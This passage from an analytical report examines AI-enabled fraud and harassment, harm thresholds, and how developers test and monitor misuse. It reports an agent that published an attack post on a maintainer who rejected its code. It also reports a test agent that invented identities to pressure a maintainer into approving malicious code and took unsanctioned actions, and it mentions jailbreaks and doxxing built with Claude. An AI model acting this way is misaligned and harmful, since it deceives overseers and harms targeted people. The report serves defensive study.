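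| California's SB 53 | More than $1 billion | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | A single incident |
| Frontier Model Forum | Tens of billions of dollars | "Severe harm to many people" | None stated |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | Tens of billions of pounds | More than 1,000 dead | An event |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Thousands dead or gravely injured | None stated |

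The Frontier Model Forum cites the British register as an example of how governments define the worst risks.

OpenAI uses two of these thresholds. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses the $1 billion figure, while its Preparedness Framework requires damage at least 200 times as large. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. But because of the higher threshold, the Preparedness Framework's definition covers less economic harm than the law does.

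The next table compares the thresholds with several ways of counting fraud. In it, "tens of billions" means $20 billion and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the lowest natural readings. The gang in the second row takes in $5,000 a day, roughly the amount OpenAI inferred for the "Date Bait" operation.

| What one counts | Loss | Over $1 billion? | Over $20 billion? | Over $200 billion? |
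|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average AI-related complaint | $40,000 | No | No | No |
| One gang for a year | $1.8 million | No | No | No |
| All AI-related complaints, 2025 | $893 million | Narrowly no | No | No |
| All investment fraud, 2025 | $8.6 billion | Yes | No | No |
| All complaints, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Yes | Narrowly | No |
| All complaints, 2020 to 2025 | $71 billion | Yes | Yes | No |

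Fraud comes nowhere near any threshold if each incident is counted separately. At $5,000 a day, the gang would need more than 500 years to take $1 billion. Total fraud losses in a year, however, are already about twenty times the sum in California's law, although the law would not add them together in that way.

Counting losses by offender gives results somewhere in between. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, notes that transnational crime groups conduct or facilitate many large fraud schemes and run them through scam centres. A single group could therefore be responsible for far greater losses than those from any one incident. But investigators often can't tell which losses were caused by the same group.

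A developer deciding whether to release a model would most want to know the losses linked to each model. Neither police force publishes that figure, and victims could rarely supply it because they don't know which model generated the messages they received.

The period over which losses are counted matters as much as the unit. OpenAI's definition doesn't give a period, and any steady loss will eventually pass any fixed sum. At the 2025 rate, the losses reported to the FBI would pass $200 billion in a little under ten years. OpenAI probably didn't intend losses to be added up over a decade, but its definition doesn't rule that out.

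### An operation that reaches 25,000 people

The network of dating apps that ran on Claude reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. To take $1 billion from that many people, an operation would need $40,000 from each. If it reached 25,000 new people every two weeks for a year, it would need about $1,540 from each of the 650,000.

The loss per paying victim required to reach the threshold *H* is *H* ÷ (*n* × *r* × *q*), where *n* is the number of people reached in each round, *r* is the number of rounds and *q* is the share of people who pay. The table shows how quickly the required loss changes.

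| Threshold | One fortnight, everyone pays | 26 fortnights, everyone pays | 26 fortnights, one in 100 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $40,000 | $1,540 | $154,000 |
| $20 billion | $800,000 | $30,800 | $3.1 million |
| $200 billion | $8 million | $308,000 | $31 million |

The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints is also $40,000, the figure in the first column, but it covers only people who complained, often because they had lost a lot. The 25,000 include everyone who exchanged messages with a persona, so the FBI's average doesn't show that a billion-dollar fortnight is realistic. If each of the 25,000 had spent $50 on coins, the studio would have taken $1.25 million in the fortnight, or $32.5 million in a year at that rate.

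The last column is a better guide to an investment scam, and its first row is more plausible than it looks. The average AI-related investment complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved about $145,000. An operation that kept up this pace for a year and took that much from one person in 100 would collect nearly $1 billion. That would require 6,500 victims, though, and the FBI received only 4,356 AI-related investment complaints in all of 2025, covering all scam operations combined.

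The conversations would cost too little to prevent this. At the earlier rough estimate of $11 per person for three months of romance-scam messages, conversations with 650,000 people would cost about $7 million. Finding that many new people also looks possible, since the trafficked worker Kinetz interviewed had targeted some 50,000 in a month. It would be much harder to launder $1 billion, or to run at that size for a year without a platform, a bank or the AI provider noticing. Prosecutors and courts would still have to decide whether 26 rounds count as one incident.

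No plausible version of the example reaches OpenAI's threshold. To reach it, a single operation would need to take $31 million from each of 6,500 people, and hardly anyone has that much money.

### How much of the loss AI accounts for

The totals include losses from scams that would have happened without AI. AI's contribution, or its uplift expressed in money, is *T* × *s* × *a*, where *T* is total losses, *s* is the share of those losses that came from scams using AI, and *a* is the fraction of that share that would not have occurred without AI.

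Only *T* has a published value that is of much use. The values of *s* and *a* in the table are illustrative, except for the 4.3%, which comes from taking the FBI's label at face value.

| Assumption | *s* | *a* | AI's contribution to losses reported to the FBI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims spot all the AI, and it helps a little | 4.3% | 10% | $89 million |
| Scams using AI take three dollars in ten, and it helps moderately | 30% | 20% | $1.3 billion |
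| Scams using AI take most of the money, and it helps a lot | 80% | 50% | $8.4 billion |

The highest estimate is more than 90 times the lowest, and current evidence doesn't rule out either. Even the highest is less than half of the Forum's threshold, though it leaves out losses that victims didn't report to the FBI. The estimates also don't subtract the losses that people avoided by asking a chatbot to check a suspicious message.

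The trend in total losses also reveals little about *a*. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the next three years they grew by 21%, 33% and 26%, so the growth rates show no obvious jump from AI. In dollars, however, the two largest increases came in 2024 and 2025, at over $4 billion each. Changes in victims' willingness to report losses could also have raised or lowered the figures.

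Investigators could estimate *a* better by measuring whether a gang's takings fall when it loses access to its model. If OpenAI bans a network on a known date and banks can identify the accounts that collected its money, investigators can check whether payments into those accounts fall afterwards and for how long. A lasting drop would suggest that the model mattered a good deal, while a drop of only a week would suggest that the gang had switched to another model.

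For a decision about one release, the estimate must also include the model's share of scammers' AI use and the part of its contribution that they couldn't get from another model. Suppose the model has a quarter of the use. If scammers could replace 90% of what it did for them, holding it back would prevent about $31 million in losses a year, using the middle estimate. If they could replace only half, it would prevent about $1 billion, using the highest estimate. The $100 million yearly threshold suggested earlier for a lower tier falls between these figures, so a developer could set it today and still not know whether its model had crossed it.

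### Whether losses to different people add up

Suppose a scam takes $1,540 from each of 650,000 people, and a cyberattack destroys $1 billion of equipment in one afternoon. The total losses are about equal, but moral philosophers disagree about whether the harms are equally severe.

One view is that harms to different people add up, so the natural measure is a yearly total, and single incidents have no special status. Even then, equal losses don't mean equal harm, because $1,540 matters much more to someone living on a state pension than to an insurance company. The scam could easily be worse than the cyberattack if it took the money from poor households and the attack hit a rich, well-insured firm.

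Others compare harms person by person. Nobody in the scam loses more than $1,540, and they deny that any number of losses that size could outweigh a death. They should also be uneasy about every threshold that can be met by either financial losses or casualties. California's threshold implies about $20 million for each death or serious injury, the British register's at least £20 million for each death, and OpenAI's around $100 million for each death or grave injury. Legislators and companies may not have meant the money and the casualties to be equivalent, but they did decide that either would be enough to meet the threshold.

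On a third view, harms add up only if each is serious enough to compare with the gravest harm at stake. Losing your home or retirement savings might qualify, but overpaying for coins in a dating app would not. This view suggests counting the people ruined as well as the dollars lost. The FBI comes close to this by reporting that 12,444 complainants aged 60 or over each lost more than $100,000, but it doesn't record how much they had left, which would be a better measure of ruin.

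The disagreement matters less when a fraud test would take only some staff time and perhaps cause a short delay, as is usually the case. People who refuse to weigh small losses against a death still have no reason to put a company's convenience above a pensioner's savings. Their view supports leaving fraud out of a threat model only if the staff involved would otherwise be reducing the risk of mass deaths. Given the earlier points about scarce effort, this seems true of only some staff.

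### Why sudden harm might be worse

The Forum and OpenAI both give extra weight to harm that arrives all at once, with good reason. Sudden losses can overwhelm banks' fraud teams. They also spread, because a payment system that fails on payday leaves shops and landlords short of money. And when only a few people lose money at a time, everyone else can help cover the losses. Insurance depends on this, and so does the British reimbursement scheme, in which banks carry the cost of many unrelated frauds.

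The Frontier Model Forum quotes a definition of a catastrophic incident from FEMA, America's emergency agency. It covers damage or disruption so extraordinary that it severely affects things like infrastructure, national morale and the functions of government, and it sets no dollar threshold. The losses reported to the FBI in 2025 come to roughly $60 for each American, spread over a year, and they plainly did not disrupt the country in that sense.

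Sharing losses helps a victim only if someone else covers part of hers. If her bank won't reimburse her, she bears the whole loss, even if the rest of the economy is unaffected. Recovering the money is often difficult too. FATF points out that criminals ask for cryptocurrency or quickly convert the proceeds into it, while investigators need time to trace the money.

AI could also make losses from fraud rise more suddenly. Unconnected gangs may use the same model, and if a new version is much better at deceiving people, they could all improve within days of its release. Losses that used to be independent would then rise together. Nobody has yet recorded such a jump, and open-weight models may spread the improvement over months. If one did happen, fraud would fit the Forum's velocity feature much better than it does now.

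People also get used to steady harm. Fraud makes up roughly 40% of the crime that official surveys measure in England and Wales, according to The Record, and the National Assessment Centre (2026), a British government body, judged that the threat had probably grown between 2023 and 2025. Yet Britain loses £3.2 billion to fraud each year without an inquiry, while a cyberattack that cost that much in a day would lead to one.

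Suddenness is therefore a good reason to block a release only over harms that nobody could contain afterwards. But a loss that would count as severe if it happened all at once should not be treated as minor because it took twelve months.

### Harm that money does not measure

Financial loss is a misleading measure of the harm some crimes cause. In 2025, the FBI received 11,316 reports from people under 20 of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. The losses came to $1.3 million, or about $115 a report. That figure reflects how little money teenagers have and doesn't measure their fear. City of London Police say fraud victims can also lose confidence, peace of mind and trust in other people.

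Reported losses also understate the harm from cyberattacks, so correcting for this doesn't automatically favour fraud. Victims of ransomware, which locks a computer until they pay, reported only $32 million in losses to the FBI in 2025, a small fraction of the losses from romance fraud. That figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and the FBI calls the resulting loss rate artificially low. Ranking the two by reported losses would badly underrate an attack that closed a hospital.

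The worst uncounted harm of romance and investment scams is to some of the people who carry them out. Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI says that the criminal organisations behind it, mostly in Southeast Asia, use trafficking victims as forced labour. A threshold in dollars would include the money lost but not the harm to these workers.

Counting forced labour makes present-day scams look much worse, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case against agents. If gangs stopped trafficking people because agents were cheaper, scam victims could lose more money while far fewer people were held captive. The gangs might instead keep their captives and put them to other work, such as video calls. A developer judging the total harm would need to know which was happening, and could not learn this from loss figures alone.

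## Harassment and impersonation of chosen people

Financial losses are a poor measure of some frauds and almost useless for harassment. A man who threatens his former wife from forty accounts may take no money from her, even if the threats lead her to leave her job and move to another town. Nobody can usefully add her fear to that of a reporter whose address strangers have posted online. Counting victims is also inadequate, because it treats a week of insults and a year of stalking alike.

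Harassers also often know their victims. Roughly a quarter of women who have had a partner have suffered violence from one, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to abuse. Controlling partners increasingly use phones and online accounts to exert control. A partner needs little reconnaissance because he already knows where the woman lives and what frightens her. An agent could still save him effort by writing to her from false accounts at all hours. A test based on the six stages of a fraud would miss much of what he does, because those stages describe a stranger looking for money.

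### What the harassment benchmarks measure

AgentHarm, an earlier test of agent misuse that UK AISI describes, has 110 malicious tasks covering 11 kinds of harm, including harassment. But harassers react to their victims and keep contacting them, so later researchers have tested whole conversations.

In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent harass another for up to ten turns. They based the opening messages on real abuse from Instagram and Twitter. A separate model sorted each message into one of eight kinds of harassment or marked it as a refusal. The agents ran on two models that are now old, the small, open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and the closed Gemini 2.0 Flash.

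When the harasser had only a role and a goal, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with Llama and 39% with Gemini. Further training on hostile conversations raised both figures above 95%. The paper's abstract gives 98.46% for Gemini without this training, but that figure comes from a run in which the agent also had planning instructions.

Most of the abuse consisted of insults, which anyone can write without AI. The benchmark therefore measures how willing a model is to be abusive and provides little evidence about uplift. Threats are more serious, and the extra training raised the share of Gemini results containing threats or blackmail from 12% to 52%. Padhi and colleagues recorded almost no "flooding", in which a harasser swamps someone with messages, but the two agents took turns, so the harasser couldn't send 500 messages without a reply. Flooding is probably the easiest kind of harassment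 for an agent to do in volume.

The results on persistence are more informative. In some runs, the unmodified Llama insulted the victim in about 41% of first turns but only 13% of fifth turns. After the extra training, the rate rose from 42% in the first turn to 68% in the fifth. A test of one message would miss this difference, which matters because a model that becomes more polite over time is of limited use to someone planning a long campaign.

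*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026), a later paper, covers manipulation within relationships. Its 110 requests are split between people trying to manipulate someone and people worried that someone is manipulating them. A model can't pass by refusing everything, because the second group needs help. Such help is currently often poor. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four models in which 60% of responses about abuse through technology lacked critical safety warnings.

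Tan and colleagues tested a small model running locally with simulated tools. Compared with a general safety instruction, a filter designed for relationship harm raised refusals to manipulators by 33.6 percentage points and protective answers to potential victims by 39.1 points. Both the filter and the evaluation relied on automated judging, so the results probably overstate the filter's benefit. The follow-up, *HRGuard* (2026), has 1,000 five-turn conversations, including cases with repeated contact and an agent that remembers earlier sessions. Half of the conversations reword the other half, to check whether phrasing affects the outcome.

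These benchmarks would help a developer find out whether a model goes along with an abuser. None of them measures how many people one operator could harass for several weeks, which a harassment threshold would require.

### Researching strangers cheaply

The research stage is easier to measure, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it with real people in *Profiling for Pennies*. Their agent started with the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and searched the public web for more information about them. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, for less than $3. Human experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes.

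All the experts' facts were correct, compared with 93% of the agent's, so the agent's average profile contained about seven false statements. A harasser may not care about these errors, but if one is a wrong address, the threats will reach someone uninvolved. Academics also have unusually large public records, so an agent would presumably find less about most other people.

Safeguards depended heavily on how the researchers used the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its "deep research" mode, but only about 3% of requests when it ran inside Chen and colleagues' own agent. A developer that tested only its finished product could therefore overestimate the model's safeguards.

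In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found a much more harmful use of personal data. A French-speaking activist had used Claude to build "fafsearch", a platform for doxxing (exposing people's private information). It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The activist combined these with data stolen from political parties, media organisations and their suppliers. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anyone who could reach the anonymous site could look up people linked to a particular political movement by name.

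Anthropic calls this one of its clearest cases of AI-assisted software engineering applied to a mass attack on privacy. One person built the whole platform. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone used it to find and threaten a person on the list. Claude helped by breaking into systems and writing software, so a benchmark that looks for abusive messages would have missed it. Existing cybersecurity tests would cover some of these abilities.

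### Two attacks on software maintainers

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping".

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it beforehand. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human posed as an AI. His evidence for autonomy is that the agent was active for 59 hours straight and that its long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. Some caution is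 reasonable because humans were behind much of the supposed AI activity on moltbook, a social network for agents, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

The operator's published instructions were fairly mild. They told the agent to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also not to be obnoxious or leak private information. If they are genuine, a filter for malicious instructions would have flagged very little. Someone who actually wanted to defame Shambaugh could presumably have got a similar post by asking for it.

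The case is weaker evidence about sustained harassment. The agent published one hostile post, later apologised and made no other attacks, so this was closer to a single act of defamation than to a campaign. Shambaugh also had a blog and plenty of readers, which helped him answer the accusations. A private person with no audience would have had a much harder time. Even Shambaugh had trouble controlling what others wrote about the affair. The Shamblog describes how a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI to fabricate quotations in an article about it, which the site then withdrew.

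An agent pressured another maintainer that July, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI found no resulting harm.

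The incident shows that a current model can create a fake crowd and direct it at a chosen person without being told to deceive anyone. It doesn't show that someone could get a commercial product to run such a campaign on request. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and a model might refuse an explicit request for something it did here as a step towards another goal. AISI also can't be certain how far the agent believed it was still in a fictional exercise. Because the maintainer didn't give in, the incident provides no evidence that such pressure works.

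### Impersonating someone the target knows

Someone who impersonates a friend or colleague has the target's trust from the first message, which a romance scammer has to spend weeks winning. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. Many of the recipients were current or former officials.

Anthropic's September report describes a longer deception, in which operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, cloned an activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realise AI was involved. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles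 of dozens of people in Iran.

The activist could be blamed for things he never said, and his contacts might reveal opinions that could endanger them to someone they took for a friend. Neither harm involves a payment. A skilled human could also imitate the activist, but would struggle to read thousands of posts and keep up many conversations at once. The agent's uplift here seems to come mainly from memory and stamina, much as it does in fraud.

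Voice impersonation is harder for a language model's developer to assess. In a separate operation, someone working alongside an Iranian security unit cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and used Claude's custom-skills feature to organise propaganda production. A realistic test would have to combine a model with outside voice software, because testing the model's text alone would leave out the cloned voice that convinces the listener.

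Impersonation has one weakness that romance scams lack, which is that a suspicious contact can often reach the real person another way. That is a good defence for a relative who gets an alarming phone call, but a poor one for a dissident whose calls the authorities may be monitoring.

### Tracing a harasser without a payment

A victim of harassment can see the messages, and the company that hosts the model has records of the account that produced them, but neither can easily link the messages to the account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators can usually solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs, financial trails and court orders, but that they can't do this for thousands of cases. If the offender wants only to make someone suffer, investigators have no financial trail to follow.

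Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. An authorised body, such as the police, would then ask the hosting company to search its records from that time for the signal. If operators try to remove obvious markers, the signal can be a combination of subject and tone that the agent needs to do its job. This could work quite well against harassment, since an agent that adapts to its victim has to read her replies. It wouldn't catch an agent that only sends messages, or one that uses a model on the offender's own computer.

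Finding the account may not identify the offender either. The builder of fafsearch ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so tracing the account would have led to the theft victims. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies. None of those companies saw all of the agent's activity, so the police would have had to ask each one.

When the offender is a former partner, the victim often already knows who is responsible but needs proof. A match in a company's records could be valuable evidence in court.

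### How harassment differs from fraud on the Forum's features

The Frontier Model Forum's four features give a different result for harassment than for fraud.

| Feature | Fraud | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Fits fairly well, because agents can replace staff | Weak for one victim, stronger when one person pursues many |
| Severity and scale | Arguable from yearly totals | Can be grave for each victim, but has no common unit |
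| Credibility | Common crime without a clear route to extreme harm | The same, except for a possible route through people in public roles |
| Velocity and irreversibility | Poor fit | Good fit for exposed private data, poor for long campaigns |

Labour limits a scam gang much more than it limits a stalker, because the gang needs hundreds of victims, while a man obsessed with one woman may already spend all his free time on her. An agent would let him do more, but it would make a bigger difference to someone who wanted to harass a whole newsroom. A new frontier model also gives harassers little extra help with writing insults and threats, since even an old eight-billion-parameter model wrote abuse in most of Padhi and colleagues' trials.

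The clearest difference between doxxing and fraud is that doxxing can't be undone. A bank can refund stolen money, but strangers who have seen an address will still know it. Doxxing can also harm many people at once. Everyone listed on fafsearch became searchable when its builder published it, and a developer that discovered the platform a week later could close the builder's account without protecting any of them. Repeated threats from an agent do harm more slowly, and a developer or platform can in principle interrupt them.

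The argument from existing institutions is also weaker for harassment than for fraud. Banks that must reimburse fraud victims have a reason to protect them, but no company has to compensate a woman for threats sent through its service. Platforms can close accounts, but a harasser can abandon each account after one message because he doesn't need to receive anything through it.

### Whether silencing people could be severe for society

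Harassment could lead to severe harm in a way that ordinary fraud does not. A country depends on fairly small numbers of journalists, judges and election workers, so an attacker could disrupt their work without reaching millions of people. At Chen and colleagues' prices, profiling 10,000 of them would cost less than $30,000. A hundred copies of the agent could finish in about 35 hours, while one human expert would need roughly a year and a half of full-time work and would find far fewer facts. Less is probably public about election workers than about academics, but home towns and relatives' names could be enough to make a threat frightening.

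Governments already use AI for related work. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit focused on religious groups that has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another China-based operator planned a campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora that included mass reporting, in which many accounts complain to a platform about the same person. A third operation, which Anthropic linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan.

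These cases show that people with resources want to discredit or intimidate their critics and that AI makes the preparation easier, but they don't show that anyone fell silent as a result. Anthropic found that most content from the influence operations it studied attracted little or no genuine engagement. That finding is less reassuring for harassment, because a threat can work even if only its target reads it.

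It's hard to predict how people would react to so many threats. They might learn to ignore them, as most people ignore spam, and employers could filter their messages. But an election worker who receives 500 threats can't tell whether one comes from a neighbour with a gun. The automated messages could make her more afraid or hide a serious threat that the police should see.

If large numbers of election workers did resign, the usual thresholds would capture little of the harm. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a country could lose a tenth of its election workers in the month before a vote with little of any of these. The FEMA definition that the Forum quotes is more suitable because it includes damage to the functions of government. An election also has a fixed date, so a developer that found the harassment campaign three weeks later might be too late to prevent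 the harm.

It is plausible enough to study whether agents could drive large numbers of people out of public work, and this is probably more plausible than impersonation causing remote banking to collapse. But nobody has shown that agents can do it, so the scenario is still too speculative to justify holding back a model. Election offices could help settle the matter by recording threats and resignations together. If staff targeted by agents resigned much more often than colleagues in similar jobs, that would be far better evidence than a count of abusive messages.

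## What to assess first, and at what stage

OpenAI tests whether its new models will help commit fraud. Anthropic tests how well its models could run a covert influence campaign, which takes many of the same skills as harassment. Neither company's framework sets a score on these tests that would delay a release. Developers have already accepted some of the work. The open questions are which abilities to test, how much to leave to monitoring, and what should happen after a bad result.

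### What the latest system cards cover

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the most direct test. OpenAI built agent tasks that resemble difficult conversations from real use, and graded the model's actions as well as its final reply. It ran the tasks without the filters that surround the model in its products. Astra handled harmful requests, including requests to commit fraud, more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

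That result measures Astra's willingness, not how good a scammer it would be if someone got past its refusals. Developers try to measure that kind of capability for weapons. The scores are also poor for tracking change over time, because OpenAI deliberately picks hard cases and warns that scores in different cards are generally not comparable. Its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not fraud.

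OpenAI may also be testing the wrong models most thoroughly. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models in the family, has no separate section on harmful agent requests. Yet Anthropic found scammers on its own service using models outside its most capable lines.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. When tested as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results evidently didn't stop Anthropic from releasing it in September, though the product may still be reasonably safe because customers get the model with those safeguards in place.

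The same card describes a test in which the model has to plan and run a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. This variant did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A fraud test would need much the same design, with a simulated bank and victims instead of a simulated public. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 also has a section on influence campaigns.

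Developers decide whether to sell these models based on other risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allowed the company to offer Fable to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical capabilities. Google comes closer to covering fraud because harmful manipulation is one of its main thresholds, but the tracked capability level it assessed for Gemini 4 Argon concerns weapons. Of the developers discussed so far, only Meta names fraud as an outcome that could hold back a model.

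### Dividing effort between testing and monitoring

Testing before release is worth most when harm is sudden, irreversible and hard to see coming. Monitoring after release is worth most when harm is frequent and leaves traces. A test saves the harm that would otherwise happen before monitoring catches up, so for a steady harm its value is roughly

*V* = *q* × *u* × *h* × *d*

where *q* is the chance that the test finds a weakness the developer then fixes, *u* is the share of the harm that offenders couldn't cause with another model, *h* is the harm per week, and *d* is the number of weeks until the developer stops it.

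Suppose again that a network like the dating apps that ran on Claude has 25,000 users who each spend $50 in a fortnight, so that *h* is $625,000 a week. Let *q* be 20% and *u* be 10%, since scammers can usually switch models. The test is then worth about $12,500 if the developer takes a week to stop the network, and $325,000 if it takes half a year. If the test costs $20,000 in staff time, it is worth running for this network alone only in the second case. One test covers every network that uses the model, so its true value should be higher, but the comparison still depends heavily on *d*, the time taken to stop a network, which developers don't publish.

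The formula is not useful for a pathogen, because nearly all the harm follows from a single act. A developer that closes the account a week later prevents almost none of it.

| | How the harm arrives | Can anyone undo it? | Traces before the worst harm | Where effort should go first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Through one release, which people may not notice for days | No | Few, and mostly outside the developer's view | Testing before release |
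| Cyberattack | Within hours, sometimes after a long quiet intrusion | Partly: owners can restore systems but can't recall stolen data | Some, on the victim's network and in the model's records | Testing, plus monitoring that can interrupt an attack |
| Romance-scam network | Over months, one victim at a time | Sometimes, if a bank refunds the victim | Many: similar conversations, linked accounts, payments | Monitoring, plus a cheap test |
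| Harassment campaign | Over days or weeks for threats, at once for exposed private data | Not for exposed data | Many messages, usually no payment | Monitoring for threats, testing for mass exposure of private data |

The harassment row is split because investigators can interrupt a long campaign but can't recall exposed data. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). A campaign against a private person would probably attract less attention, but its messages would leave similar records. Before releasing a model, a developer should find out how much of the work behind a doxxing platform like fafsearch the model could do.

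Monitoring for harassment also means looking across conversations. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on self-harm and violence, where a user's intent may not be clear from any single message. The same problem arises when a man asks about his former wife's new job on Monday and her gym on Thursday.

Even where monitoring should come first, a small test before release helps the monitors. Investigators who have watched a model run a simulated scam know which tools it uses and where it needs help, and can look for those patterns. Internal use of a new model won't reveal them because staff don't run romance scams with it, though those who use it for coding may well discover that it breaks rules.

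For open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor, all four rows call for testing before release.

### Measures for harms that come in volume

In a laboratory, developers could measure the cost per completed operation, how many stages the agent finishes without human help, and how many targets each operator can handle. On a live service, they could measure how long it takes to close an offending account and how many victims it reaches before then. None of these measurements requires anyone to deceive the public.

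**Cost per completed operation** is the cost per success for a whole scam. Testers can run the scam in closed copies of a dating site, a messaging service and a bank. The cost includes failed and refused attempts. If a model refuses 95% of the time, a scammer who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting it to comply at least once. For some jailbreak results, OpenAI already counts a defence as successful only if it holds through every attempt in the attacker's budget.

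Tests with simulated victims can't show how many real people would pay, so testers should give the cost at several assumed payment rates, such as one target in 50, 500 and 5,000. They could narrow the range by testing adult volunteers who use imaginary money and know they may be talking to a dishonest AI. Because these volunteers are on their guard, they will pay less often than real targets, so their payment rate is more useful for comparing two models than for predicting losses.

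The three-month conversation that would cost about $11 on Kimi K2 would cost roughly $150 at Anthropic's rates for Fable 5.2, before any discount for repeated text. If victims lose $2,000 on average, a gang would recover the difference only if using Fable got seven more targets in every hundred to pay. If they lose $40,000, about one more in 290 would be enough. The most capable models should therefore appeal first to gangs that go after life savings, and a test built on small sales would miss those gangs.

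Testers could also estimate how much human labour an agent replaces, as Anthropic already does for biology. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's graders estimated that the work experts did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Fraud investigators could review an agent's finished work and estimate how long a scam centre's staff would have needed to do it.

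**Stages finished without a person** covers the six stages of a fraud, plus moving the money as a seventh. A tester supervises the agent in the closed environment, steps in only when it gets stuck, and records every intervention. The results should be reported stage by stage rather than as a total, because a gang can hand some stages to people much more easily than others.

**Targets handled per operator** can be calculated from the same records. If an operator works *m* minutes a day, and each target needs *i* interventions a day lasting *t* minutes each, the operator can handle *m* ÷ (*i* × *t*) targets. With a 480-minute day and one five-minute intervention per target per day, that is 96 targets. The trafficked worker whom Kinetz interviewed chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, so an agent that needed this much help would save his bosses no labor. If the agent needed five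 minutes of help per target only once every ten days, one operator could handle 960 targets.

This is also the best available measure for harassment. Other models can play the targets, so no real person has to be frightened. Testers can record how many targets one operator can keep harassing for three weeks on a simulated platform, with new accounts replacing closed ones. The test would not measure how badly a real person would suffer, but the developer mainly needs to know whether its model lets one stalker harass a hundred people.

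Developers can calculate the **time from first misuse to account closure** from records they already hold. Once investigators have linked a set of accounts to a scam, they can look up the first conversation used for it. Developers should publish the slowest cases along with the median, because a company that closes a thousand easily spotted accounts within a day can miss one large network for a year and still have a low median.

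Operations that nobody finds don't appear in these records. A developer could estimate how many it misses by having a small team plant simulated scams on the live service, with its own staff or models playing the victims and only senior managers aware of the test. Suppose that within a month the monitors catch 12 of 20 planted operations and 30 real ones. If real scams are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50, of which the monitors missed 20. Real scammers are probably better at hiding than employees with limited time, so the true number would be higher.

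Developers can also replay old traffic. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation to compare how often two models would set off its misalignment monitors. A company could similarly feed a banned scam network's conversations to a new detection system in their original order, to see on which day it would have flagged the network. This requires very few resources and involves no new victims, but it only tests detection of scams like the old ones.

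**Victims reached before closure** is the number of people an operation contacted before it was closed, which a developer can usually estimate from the number of distinct conversations. It corrects a flaw in the previous measure, because an operation closed after three days with 5,000 targets may be worse than one closed after a month with 50. The developer should report how many people were contacted, how many replied and, where a bank can supply the figure, how many paid. For harassment, the developer should also describe what was done to the victims, because sending 40 people one insult each is less serious than putting 40 people's addresses online.

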